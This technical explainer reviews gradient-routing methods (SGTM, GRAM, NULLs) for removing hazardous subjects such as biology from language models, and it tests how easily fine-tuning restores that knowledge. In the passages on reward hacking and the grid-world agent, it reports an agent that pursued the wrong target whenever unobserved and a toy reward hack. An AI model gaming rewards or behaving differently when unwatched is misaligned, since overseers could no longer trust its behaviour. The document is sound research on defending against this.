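**Labelled forget data updates only the forget parameters.** The whole network makes the prediction, and backpropagation computes every gradient. The training code then sets the retain parameters' gradients to zero before the optimiser updates the weights, so the labelled data doesn't change the weights that will remain after ablation. The forget parameters can still use what the rest of the network computes, so they need to learn only what it lacks. Shilov and colleagues compare this to training an adapter on a frozen model.

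**The model trains on labelled retain data with the forget parameters set to zero.** This prevents it from relying on weights that it will lose. It also stops these examples from changing the forget parameters, with no further masking. The gradient of a unit's output weight is proportional to the unit's activation, and the gradient of its input weight is proportional to the output weight. When the activation and output weight are both zero, so are both gradients. The forget parameters return to their former values for the next batch.

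**Unlabelled data updates all parameters.** The developer doesn't know what these examples teach, so the network trains on them normally. They make up most of the corpus. In the bilingual test, Shilov and colleagues treated 75% of the English text as unlabelled and 25% as labelled retain data. Unlabelled data also includes any forget data that the classifier missed, and the method relies on absorption to handle it.

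Labelled retain data is run without the forget parameters because the model has to be trained in the form the developer will deploy. In the toy network from the first section, y = (a + b)x, ordinary training gave the two weights equal values, so deleting b halved the answer. If b is the forget weight and is off during training on general examples, a rises to 1 alone, and deleting b changes nothing. After ordinary training, deletion can do more damage in a deep network, because each block takes the output of the earlier blocks as its input. Deleting a few units near the bottom gives every later block inputs unlike those it was trained on.

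A small share of such training can be enough. Suppose most general examples run with both weights active, and the rest run with b off. The first kind requires a + b = 1, and the second requires a = 1. The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, and training reaches it if it runs long enough, whatever the proportion of each kind. A real network never fits its data exactly, so some dependence on the forget parameters can remain. When Shilov and colleagues trained a larger model on Wikipedia, they used only 10% of the non-biology text as labelled retain data.

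### Masking parameter gradients or activation gradients

The stop-gradient code masks the gradients of activations, the values that the network computes during the forward pass, while SGTM masks the gradients of parameters. Both are meant to keep forget data from changing the retain parameters, but they have different side effects.

In an MLP, the gradient for the output matrix W₂ is the product of the hidden activations h and the gradient at the output o. Backpropagation reaches W₂ before h, so masking the gradient at h does not change this product and protects only the weights that come before h in the forward pass. Forget data still updates W₂, even in the rows that belong to retain units. The same is true of the MLP's output bias and of the attention layer's output matrix and bias.

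For example, suppose an MLP has one retain unit and one forget unit, no nonlinearity, and an input and weights all equal to 1. Suppose also that the gradient at the output is −1 on a forget example.

| Gradient at | Ordinary training | Activation masking | Parameter masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input weight of retain unit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output weight of retain unit | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Input weight of forget unit | −1 | −1 | −1 |
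| Output weight of forget unit | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Input to the MLP | −2 | −1 | −2 |

Activation masking lets the forget example update the retain unit's output weight. It also cuts the gradient path through the retain unit, which halves the gradient reaching earlier blocks. The forget parameters in those blocks therefore receive a gradient that doesn't match their effect on the loss. Parameter masking discards the unwanted updates only after backpropagation, so every forget weight receives its true gradient.

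Shilov and colleagues compared the two on the task of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The activation version finished training with losses that a model trained on filtered data reached about 20% of the way through its run. This version also left whole layers unmasked, as in Cloud and colleagues' original design, so the type of mask may not explain the entire gap. Shilov and colleagues also isolated the leak through the output matrices by using SGTM but letting forget data update those matrices and the biases. The resulting model predicted general text better but had a worse trade-off between general knowledge and removal than full SGTM or simple filtering.

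Another approach is to switch off the retain parameters in the forward pass on forget data. This also stops most of the unwanted updates, but the small forget part must then make predictions without the rest of the network. In tests, this approach achieved a trade-off about as good as that of simple filtering but took more computation.

### One biology batch and one general batch

The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, and SGTM reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each block. An automatic topic classifier supplied the labels.

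When the model trains on a batch of articles labelled as biology, the embeddings turn each token into a vector, which passes through the blocks. All 32 heads and all 4,096 units in each block are active, so the forget head and the 64 forget units can build on what the retain parameters have computed. The last layer produces the predictions, and backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight. The training code then sets the gradients of the retain parameters to zero, so the optimiser updates only the forget head and the forget units. Any resulting improvement in predicting these articles comes from the changes to those weights.

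When a batch is labelled as general text, such as articles on medieval history, the forget head and forget units are set to zero. The other 31 heads and 4,032 units make the prediction alone, as they will after ablation, and the optimiser updates them with ordinary gradients.

| Weights | Act on biology batch | Change on biology batch | Act on general batch | Change on general batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
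| Token embeddings | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 31 retain heads per block | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1 forget head per block | yes | yes | no | no |
| 4,032 retain units per block | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 64 forget units per block | yes | yes | no | no |
| Output biases | yes | no | yes | yes |

On an unlabelled batch, every entry would be "yes". The table leaves out the normalisation layers, which rescale the vectors between layers and have few weights. Shilov and colleagues count these weights as shared, so forget data can still affect what remains by changing them.

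This strict separation weakens the full model, which matters if the developer also wants to give that model to trusted users. Shilov and colleagues measured the shortfall by how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Before ablation, the full SGTM model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation, because one head and 64 units per block were too few to learn the subject well. The team then let biology text update the embeddings and the MLP output matrices, and raised the number of forget units to 256. With this looser masking, the shortfall in biology before ablation fell to 30%. Removal was somewhat less complete, since the shortfall after ablation was 88%, compared with 95% for a model trained without the articles labelled as biology.

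### Separate modules for separate domains

Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) makes this trade-off adjustable and allows several kinds of knowledge in one model, each with its own switch. As Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe it, the developer starts with a standard transformer and adds small extra MLPs, called auxiliary modules, beside the main MLP in every block. There is one module per block for each sensitive domain. The layer's output is the sum of the active parts:

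h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the main MLP, which Roland and colleagues call the core, and E₂, E₃ and so on are the auxiliary modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. The data's label determines the other mᵢ during training, and the developer sets them at deployment. The general weights are the core and everything else outside the auxiliary modules, including the attention layers and embeddings.

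The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core and had 49.2 million parameters across the 24 blocks. The domains together made up 1% of the training data.

When a batch comes from one of the domains, the core and that domain's module both make the prediction. The module always learns from the batch, but the general weights learn from it only with a probability that the paper calls auxiliary spread. At 0, the general weights never learn from domain text, as in SGTM, and at 1 they always do.

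Roland and colleagues varied this setting on a model of 26 million parameters trained on synthetic children's stories, with four story topics as the domains. They measured the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the tested model. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good, and a low ratio on a removed topic means little of it remains.

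| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The last column shows the ratio after brief fine-tuning on the removed topics. Letting the general weights learn from domain text improved performance on both what the developer wanted to keep and what they wanted to remove. Even with a spread of 0, the ratio for the removed topics was 0.69, because the model already learns most of their vocabulary and grammar from ordinary stories. Filtering the topics out of the training data gave a similar ratio of 0.78. Roland and colleagues recommend a spread between 0.3 and 0.5.

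General batches always use the core. With a second probability, called core robustness, training also turns on one randomly chosen module, and the batch updates that module along with the general weights. This prepares the model to handle general text while a module is on, which it must do in GRAM because a virology laboratory will ask it about other subjects too. In SGTM, the danger was instead that the model would come to need the forget parameters to handle general text.

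The sweep over this setting shows both failures. With core robustness at 0, the modules never train on general stories, and the compute ratio on those stories fell from 0.98 with all modules deleted to 0.87 with one active. With core robustness at 1, the core never trains alone, and the ratio with all modules deleted fell to 0.79. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the two configurations had about the same ratio, roughly 0.93. Raising the setting made the modules less specialised, so performance on the kept topics fell from 1.05 to 0.92 over the whole range.

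GRAM can also train on unlabelled text, using a rule close to SGTM's. The core and all the modules take part in the prediction, and all of them are updated.

Roland and colleagues found that a detail of how they froze weights had a large effect. Large batches don't fit in memory, so training code usually splits a batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then takes one optimiser step. If one micro-batch contains virology and the next contains general text, the sum mixes their gradients, which can't then be separated. This mostly harmed the modules, whose rare domain examples were diluted by general text. They fixed this by choosing which modules may learn from each micro-batch and running the others on copies of their weights that are constants in the backward pass. This applies the stop-gradient function to the weights instead of the activations, so gradients still flow through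 a frozen module to earlier layers, as under parameter masking, but none reaches its weights. In a single run at 200 million parameters, the change raised the compute ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed domains at about 0.7.

A weight with a zero gradient can still change under AdamW, a common optimiser, because AdamW uses running averages of past gradients and slightly shrinks the weights at each step. Like Shilov and colleagues, Roland and colleagues gave each group of weights its own optimiser, which the training code can skip when that group should not change.

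After training, the developer deletes the modules a given user should not have. Four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, and the capabilities combined well even though training had never switched on all the modules together. Roland and colleagues describe the research as preliminary in their accompanying blog post. Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied the method to its production models. It is still an open question how to turn such a model into an assistant through instruction tuning.

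### Experts and adapters

GRAM builds on DEMix layers, which Suchin Gururangan and colleagues designed for language models that cover several domains. A DEMix layer replaces the MLP with equally large MLPs called experts, one for each domain, and runs only the expert for the current domain. Removing a domain means deleting its expert. But no MLP trains on every domain, so each expert has to learn basic language from its own domain's text.

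That is difficult when the domains are small. In Roland and colleagues' test on children's stories, DEMix reached a compute ratio of 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep, while GRAM reached 0.94 and 0.95. They attribute much of the difference to GRAM's always-active core, because a GRAM module only has to add to what the core has already learned.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a DEMix model with one expert for forget stories and one for retain stories. It failed when labels were missing because unlabelled forget stories went only through the retain expert, and the model learned the topic in weights that would be kept. In SGTM and GRAM, by contrast, the weights reserved for the topic are active on unlabelled data and can contribute to the prediction.

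Another alternative is to filter the labelled domain data out of pretraining and add the knowledge back later in adapters. The standard kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B, so the layer uses W + AB. In the 800-million-parameter model, an MLP matrix connects vectors of 1,600 numbers with 6,400 hidden units, so it has 10.24 million weights. A rank-128 adapter, the size Roland and colleagues used, has 128 × (1,600 + 6,400), or about 1 million, a tenth as many.

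In one experiment, researchers trained a base model on general data only, froze it, and then trained one adapter per domain on equal amounts of domain and general text. The base never learns from labelled domain data, so this design separates general from domain learning as firmly as SGTM does. However, the general weights are finished before any domain training starts, while in SGTM and GRAM both kinds of learning happen together. As with ordinary filtering, any domain text that the classifier misses still trains the base.

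With complete labels, the adapters and GRAM performed about equally well in the main test. Roland and colleagues caution that the test favoured the adapters because it used little domain data and only one pass over it, and that the adapters' limited rank might constrain them in longer fine-tuning. Each adapter had trained alone on top of the base, and adding up the outputs of several lowered performance in every domain. The researchers do not know why GRAM's modules combine better.

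They also trained small MLPs and LoRA adapters under both procedures at 100 million parameters to check whether the shape of the extra weights matters. The two shapes gave similar results within each procedure, so the larger differences came from the training procedure.

### Sinks that need no gradient mask

Even without masking, some of what a model learns from a domain goes into a module that runs only on that domain. In GRAM's experiment on children's stories, with the general weights never frozen, the removed topics still ended at 0.89 and the kept ones at 1.04. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) builds on this tendency with a method called NULLs, which aims to let a developer remove any single source, such as one article, from a finished model.

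Each MLP contains a shared backbone of hidden units, which are always active, and a pool of "sink" units, of which each source activates a small fixed selection. A pseudo-random number generator, seeded with the name of the source, chooses the selection, so nobody has to store it. The only change to the forward pass is a multiplication of the hidden activations by this mask:

```
h = activation(x @ W1)
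h = h * mask(source_name)
out = h @ W2
```

The backward pass needs no routing rule, because an inactive sink has zero activation and so receives no gradient. The backbone learns from every source, but Ghosal and colleagues argue that a fact peculiar to one source still settles in that source's sinks. The backbone receives the same signal about the fact, but updates from all the other sources interfere with it. The sinks are active for only a fraction of those sources, so they have much less interference and fit the fact first. Once they predict it correctly, the error disappears, the backbone stops learning the fact, and whatever trace it had acquired fades. Facts that many sources repeat survive in the backbone because each source reinforces them.

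Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model trained for seven passes over Wikipedia, treating each of the roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Every MLP had 500 backbone units and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 sinks. To remove an article, they ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. Recall of facts found only in the removed article mostly collapsed, while facts shared with other articles were largely unaffected. The results were close to those of a model retrained without the article.

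This suits copyright or privacy requests better than dangerous subjects. If each paper is its own source, a virology fact that appears in hundreds of papers counts as shared, so it would be stored in the backbone. The developer could define the whole subject as one source, but would then need the same labels that SGTM and GRAM need.

If a mask is only left unused, the information stays in the weights, so this is a weak safeguard against an attacker who has them. The developer can instead permanently set the article's sinks to zero, but other articles use the same units. Two random selections of 100 units from 8,000 share about one on average, so one removal does little harm to other articles. But after about 55 removals, half of the pool would be set to zero.

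Ghosal and colleagues criticise gradient routing for needing a separate set of weights for every source, which would be unworkable with millions of sources, and for preventing joint learning across sources. The first objection is sound, but the second fits GRAM poorly, since its general weights learn from a share of the domain batches. Roland and colleagues see the frozen batches as a possible advantage over NULLs, because freezing keeps some of the domain's gradients out of the shared weights altogether. Neither team compared the two methods directly.

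## What happens to unwanted data that nobody labelled

Under gradient routing, unwanted data that the classifier missed still trains the whole network. Cloud and colleagues found that ablation nevertheless removed more of the unwanted learning than filtering did, and proposed absorption as the reason.

### The absorption hypothesis

In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, routing the labelled examples gives the forget parameters features that are also useful on other examples. A feature is a piece of the network's computation that represents something, such as the fact that a text is in Spanish. When the network reads a related unlabelled example, these features reduce its prediction error. The smaller error sends weaker gradients to the retain parameters, so they do not build the same features themselves. Cloud and colleagues add that the effect may reinforce itself, since unlabelled examples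 update the forget parameters too.

This can work only if the forget parameters are active when the network processes unlabelled data. The labelled and unlabelled examples must also have enough in common for the same features to help with both. The forget parameters need enough capacity for those features, and they must learn them sooner or faster than the rest of the network does.

### A constructed example

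In a network made up for illustration, the output is b + f, where b is a retain weight and f is a forget weight. Both start at zero. Every training example is forget data with a target of 1, and the loss is ½(b + f − 1)². A share p of the examples is labelled and updates only f. The rest are unlabelled and update both weights.

The gradient is b + f − 1 for either weight. If labelled and unlabelled examples are evenly mixed, f moves on all of them and b moves on a share 1 − p, so b = (1 − p)·f throughout training. Training stops when b + f = 1, which gives

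b = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

The weight b is what remains after the developer deletes f. It is 1/3 when half of the examples have labels and about 0.09 when 90% do. Filtering discards the labelled examples and trains on the rest. If that training runs to convergence, b reaches 1 for any labelled fraction p below 1.

The order of learning also matters. If f first trains on labelled examples alone, it reaches 1, so the unlabelled examples then produce no error and b stays at 0. If f has reached only 0.9 when the mixed training starts, the two weights divide the remaining error as before, and b ends at 0.03 when p = 0.5.

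In this network, b and f receive equal updates from every unlabelled example. Real networks have weights in series, and the gradient of a unit's input weight is proportional to its output weight, so a strong path learns faster. This network behaves similarly if b and f are each the product of two weights that start at 0.1. Each product then starts at 0.01 and grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The labelled examples give f a lead, so f takes a growing share of every unlabelled update.

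| Share of forget data with labels | b after filtering | b after masking, single weights | b after masking, two weights in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The example makes filtering look worse than it is. Real training stops long before convergence, so a filtered model that reads a few missed documents doesn't learn their subject completely. The example also has no retain data. It favours absorption by giving the forget and retain parameters equal size, whereas the forget parameters in SGTM's bilingual model are just under 2% of the weights. With 49 retain weights for every forget weight and half of the data labelled, the same calculation leaves 96% of the behaviour in the retain weights. Absorption would hardly help if it only divided the error among all the weights.

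Every example here teaches the same thing, but real forget data teaches many things. Features learned from labelled documents on influenza may help little in predicting an unlabelled document on smallpox.

### Labels on a few words

Cloud and colleagues first tested whether routing one word would also localise related words. They trained a 20-layer, 303-million-parameter model on educational web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient to all but the first number in the vector passed between layers, from layer 6 to layer 18. After training, they ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token's output weights aligned with that first number. "California" ranked highest, followed by its variants, then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, none of which they had routed. Adding a constant to this number made the model write about California.

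The ranking is suggestive, but it supports only part of the hypothesis. Words with similar uses tend to have similar output weights in any language model, so "Oregon" might align with the California number for that reason alone. The ranking also doesn't show whether the model represented Oregon elsewhere, which the third step is meant to test.

The virology trial, in which Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, offers a more direct measure. They deleted the reserved units, repaired the model on web text and briefly retrained it on two biology documents. Its loss was then 0.182 higher than before the deletion on weapons-related biology text, and 0.032 higher on web text. The rise on the biology text was still 0.171 when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the model had also become worse at predicting words that nobody had labelled.

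### Forest stories with missing labels

In their children's-story experiment, Cloud and colleagues varied the share of forest stories that were labelled and treated the unlabelled ones as retain data. They compared their procedure with filtering, DEMix, and RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the forget data. For each method, they measured how much the loss on forest stories rose, immediately and after retraining on 64 forest stories.

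Whenever some labels were missing, routing raised the loss more than any other method, both immediately and after retraining. With complete labels, RMU caused the largest immediate rise, and filtering held up best against retraining.

DEMix cannot absorb unlabelled stories because its forget expert is inactive on them. In the constructed example, this corresponds to switching f off on unlabelled data, so b has to reach 1 alone. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forget expert made the model better at forest stories, because the retain expert had trained on far more text.

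This experiment is weaker evidence for absorption than the comparison suggests, because routing also damaged the model's performance on ordinary stories, and a model that has become worse at everything will also have a higher loss on forest stories. The damage grew with the amount of data routed. In a sample from a version trained on more stories, the ablated model continued an opening about a girl named Lily by writing that the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". With complete labels, once Cloud and colleagues corrected for this general damage, routing resisted retraining only about as well as RMU.

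The other problem is the mask that Cloud and colleagues used on labelled forest stories. In the first five layers, it gave the original neurons a learning rate of −0.75 times the normal one on words found only in forest stories, such as "tree", and intermediate values on words that were just more common there, such as "bird". Each labelled story therefore pushed the original neurons away from predicting "tree", which may have reversed some of what they had learned from the unlabelled stories. This suppression could happen without any absorption. SGTM's masks only set gradients to zero, so its results do not have this problem.

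### Spanish stories with missing labels

Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels on the 64-million-parameter bilingual model, which was trained on 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of the same stories in Spanish. They removed the labels from varying shares of the Spanish stories and mixed these with the unlabelled English. For comparison, they trained filtered models on everything except the labelled Spanish.

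After ablation, a model may assign such low probabilities to Spanish tokens that its loss is huge even if it still knows some of the language. Shilov and colleagues therefore corrected each model after training by fitting one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They fitted these numbers on both languages and weighted English a hundred times as heavily, so that the correction could not improve the Spanish score by making the English score worse.

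The filtered models' Spanish loss dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. SGTM's fell much more slowly, and at every nonzero share of missing labels it stayed higher than the losses of both filtering and Cloud and colleagues' original form of routing. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 7 million tokens, the SGTM model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never seen any. Its English was somewhat worse than the filtered model's, about as good as that model's had been 80% of the way through training. Because a weaker model could also have a higher Spanish loss, Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same English loss, and SGTM had the higher Spanish loss at every level of English loss.

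The SGTM experiments also included simulated classifiers that missed some Spanish stories and flagged some English ones. Filtering removes the flagged English stories from training, while SGTM uses them to train only weights that the developer will delete. SGTM removed more Spanish knowledge than filtering wherever the classifier missed any Spanish stories, and its advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. Across most of the range, SGTM also had higher English loss than filtering. This gap was largest when the classifier was accurate, so a developer with nearly perfect labels has the least to gain from SGTM.

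### Measuring leakage

Loss does not directly measure how much a model learned from unlabelled Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues converted it into an amount of text. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss for each amount. They then found how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match the loss of an ablated SGTM model, and divided this by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens the SGTM model had read. They call this ratio leakage. For filtering it is 1 by definition, since a filtered model is an ordinary model that has read everything the filter missed.

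With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.

Leakage was lower in larger models at every share of missing labels, across four sizes from 8 to 64 million parameters. All four models reserved one attention head and 64 MLP units per block as forget parameters, so the reserved share of MLP units fell from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest. The drop in leakage suggests that the forget parameters take up more of the learning from unlabelled data than their size would predict. If that learning were spread over all the weights, leakage should have risen as the forget parameters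 became a smaller part of the model.

Shilov and colleagues contrast this trend with research on data poisoning, in which the number of poisoned documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. That would mean larger models need more accurate filters.

The larger models also trained for longer, which is a second possible cause of the trend. Training rose from about 4,000 steps for the smallest model to about 33,000 for the largest, in keeping with the usual practice of scaling data with model size. The leakage figures also omit the vocabulary correction, so some of the apparent forgetting may be superficial. Even a low leakage rate can amount to a lot of text. A leakage of 2% on 40% of the Spanish equals what an ordinary model learns from nearly 6 million tokens, an amount that hardly matters for a children's story but could matter for a weapons recipe.

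### Half the labels in GRAM

Roland and colleagues ran a similar test with more realistic subjects. They kept the four domains of their 800-million-parameter model and removed the labels from half of all training data. They trained GRAM on the unlabelled half with every module switched on. For filtering and the LoRA adapters, they had to treat that half as general text.

After removal, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Even with half of the domain text discarded, the filtered model was about as good at these subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. GRAM's performance on general text stayed competitive, so its lower ratio is not due to worse performance overall. A ratio of 0.60 still indicates substantial ability in the removed domains, although part of it reflects general language skill that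 would remain even with perfect labels.

Because every module was active, the network had no signal showing which one an unlabelled virology paper belonged to. In their blog post on the work, Roland and colleagues conclude that unrelated modules learned far less from a text than the relevant module did. They attribute this to absorption, but list as a limitation in the paper that they have not investigated this explanation directly.

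### Where the gradients go

Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism by measuring which weights an unlabelled example would change. With every mask switched off, they computed gradients on test stories in both languages for a bilingual SGTM model trained with complete labels. They then divided the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, separately for the forget and retain parameters, to get the relative change each story would cause.

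Spanish stories produced a larger relative change in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the reverse. Spanish stories also changed the forget parameters much more than English stories did. Shilov and colleagues regard this as confirming the absorption that Cloud and colleagues conjectured.

This evidence is not conclusive. Spanish stories changed the retain parameters almost as much as English ones did, which is hard to reconcile with the very low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but leave that to future work. A relative measure can also mislead when one group of weights is much larger than the other. For example, a gradient of size 2 on weights of size 10 scores higher than a gradient of size 5 on weights of size 100, although the second changes the network more in absolute terms.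 The model had also trained with complete labels, so the measurement shows what happens once the forget parameters have specialised, but not that they specialise when labels are missing from the start.

Ward and colleagues, who applied routing to reward hacking in October 2026, are more doubtful and describe their own evidence for absorption as weak. In exploratory experiments in their toy environments, which they don't report in detail, gradient norms did not differ strongly between the forget and retain parameters.

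The two results might disagree because the set-ups differ. Shilov and colleagues trained a network from scratch on two languages that share little vocabulary, so the features for Spanish are easy to separate. Ward and colleagues added two equally small adapters to an already trained language model, and in one of their toy environments the hack was only the word "indeed" added to a correct answer. Nearly all of the computation behind such an answer is the same with or without the hack. If this difference explains the disagreement, which is a guess, the Spanish result overstates what to expect when an unwanted behaviour closely resembles a wanted one.

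Ward and colleagues also separate two effects that Cloud and colleagues do not distinguish. In the first, the forget parameters already make an undetected hack likely, so the error on it is small and every weight receives a small update. Ward and colleagues call this inoculation, since an inoculation prompt works the same way. They use "absorption" only for the second effect, in which the forget parameters take a larger share of the remaining update. In the constructed example, training f first leaves b at 0 through inoculation, because no error remains to learn from. When the weights are in series, absorption also occurs, because f takes most of each update.

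Gradient norms are mainly evidence about the narrower sense, so routing could still work where the norms fail to separate, provided the forget parameters have learned enough from the labelled examples to predict the unlabelled ones. One result suggests that inoculation doesn't fully explain the effect either, because routing did better than an adapter that Ward and colleagues trained on the labelled hacks beforehand and then froze. A third possible mechanism arises in reinforcement learning, where a model that already earns its reward through detectable hacks has less to gain from trying others.

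### When the gaps in the labels follow the content

Most of the tests above removed labels at random. A random half of the Spanish stories contains all the common words and constructions in the other half, and a random half of the virology papers contains at least the most widely repeated facts. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of documents, perhaps those that use unusual terms or discuss a dangerous method in harmless language. Features built from the labelled documents may then be of little use for the missed ones.

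The constructed example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the forget data concerns influenza and half smallpox, and each subject has its own separate pair of weights in series. If the developer labels a random half of each subject's data, about 0.10 of each subject remains after ablation. If the classifier catches all the influenza and none of the smallpox, no influenza learning remains, but the smallpox weights divide their learning equally, so 0.50 of it remains. Half of the forget data is labelled in both cases. Real subjects overlap, so the figure for smallpox would probably be lower, but no experiment has measured how much lower.

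The California and virology tests show some spread from labelled words to unlabelled ones. A small reinforcement learning experiment by Cloud and colleagues addresses a related problem. An agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond to reach and a ghost to avoid. In some episodes the reward function did not distinguish between the two and rewarded the agent for reaching either. The agent could see in advance which squares were under observation, and with ordinary training it learned to avoid the ghost when observed and to head for a nearby ghost when not.

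With routing, each labelled episode updated only the part of the network reserved for the square the agent had reached, and unlabelled episodes updated both parts. Cloud and colleagues then ran the agent with the diamond part alone. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation. It could not exploit the gaps in observation the way the ordinarily trained agent had, even though it had access to their locations. But the gaps were random, and reaching an unobserved ghost takes the same skill as reaching an observed one, so the labelled episodes taught everything the unlabelled ones could.

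Roland and colleagues describe label errors that depend on content as an open question. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test is closer to real conditions, because its labels came from an automatic topic classifier and biology also appears in articles filed under other subjects.

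## How well dangerous knowledge is removed, and at what cost

Three tests bring gradient masking closer to its intended use, which is to remove hazardous science from a language model. They are Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test, Cloud and colleagues' virology trial, and Roland and colleagues' GRAM experiments, which covered four sensitive subjects and models of up to 5 billion parameters. All three teams measured the loss on the unwanted subject after ablation, then retrained the ablated models on that subject and recorded how much of the ability returned.

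### Removed or only suppressed

A model can have a high loss on a subject because it lacks the knowledge or because something blocks it from using the knowledge. Further training can show which is true. Suppose a toy model stores 1,000 facts, each in its own weight, and every answer also passes through one shared weight, the gate. Setting the gate to zero makes the model fail on all 1,000 facts. If an attacker then fine-tunes the model on ten of them, the gate is the only weight with a nonzero gradient, so it rises first and the other 990 facts come back too. If the developer had deleted the 1,000 fact weights instead, training on ten facts would have restored only those ten.

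For this reason the teams fine-tune on one set of texts and measure the loss on others. A model that never saw the subject will also improve, since it has already learned the language and much of the related science. A model trained on filtered data is therefore the natural baseline. If an ablated model relearns about as slowly as a filtered one, the knowledge has probably been removed.

### Twenty virology words

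Cloud and colleagues ran the mildest form of this test. They deleted the units to which they had routed 20 virology tokens, then trained their 0.7-billion-parameter model for 32 steps on web text to repair it and for 20 more steps on two documents of weapons-related biology. They reported the lowest loss the model reached in those last 20 steps, a choice that favours the attacker.

Loss stayed 0.182 higher on other weapons-related biology text and 0.032 higher on web text, so the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token had fallen by about 17% and 3% respectively. The lasting damage on the biology text was moderate. An attacker with only two documents is weak. The figures also compare the model with itself before the deletion, so they don't show how close it came to a model that had never read any virology.

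### Biology on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtering. They labelled each English Wikipedia article with whichever of 64 topics an automatic classifier scored highest. Articles labelled as biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens. A weak filter removed only these articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, where biology is most likely to appear under another label. The SGTM model trained on every article, with gradients masked on the biology articles. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of their training on the remaining text.

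The team reported the results as compute penalties. They trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve ℓ = α · C^−β for each kind of test article, where ℓ is the loss and C is the training compute. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 5% of the full training compute. The table shows the penalties after ablation.

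| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A negative penalty means the model did better than one trained on everything, because it spent the freed training steps on more text of that kind. SGTM ended with less biology knowledge than either filtered model, and it kept much of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. Throughout training, it had a higher biology loss than the filtered models at any given loss on the other subjects. The pattern was the same when the team repeated the experiment with military and warfare as the unwanted topic.

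It is less clear whether the trade is worth making. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM raised the penalty by 4 points on biology, 31 on the neighbouring sciences and 15 on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues concede that figures above 95% might make filtering look practical here, but argue that a few missed documents might be enough to teach a frontier model the dangerous material. The Wikipedia experiment can't test this.

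The team plotted the loss of every token in the biology test articles and found that SGTM had shifted the whole distribution moderately upwards, without a long tail of extreme values. The higher average loss therefore did not come from a few biology terms becoming almost impossible to predict while the rest stayed easy.

### How much biology it takes to relearn biology

The team then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until the biology loss fell to that of a model trained on everything. They included the unlearning method RMU for comparison.

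| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. To recover that knowledge, an attacker needed about two thirds as much text with the SGTM model and a tenth as much with the RMU model. RMU behaved much like the gate in the toy model.

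SGTM's model was slightly worse at general text, which may itself have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues controlled for this by starting the filtered models' relearning from earlier checkpoints, at 8,500 and 8,000 of about 9,700 training steps, where their general loss was close to SGTM's. With this correction, SGTM took about as long as the weak filter to return to the baseline, and it resisted relearning better than the strict filter only for about the first 100 steps.

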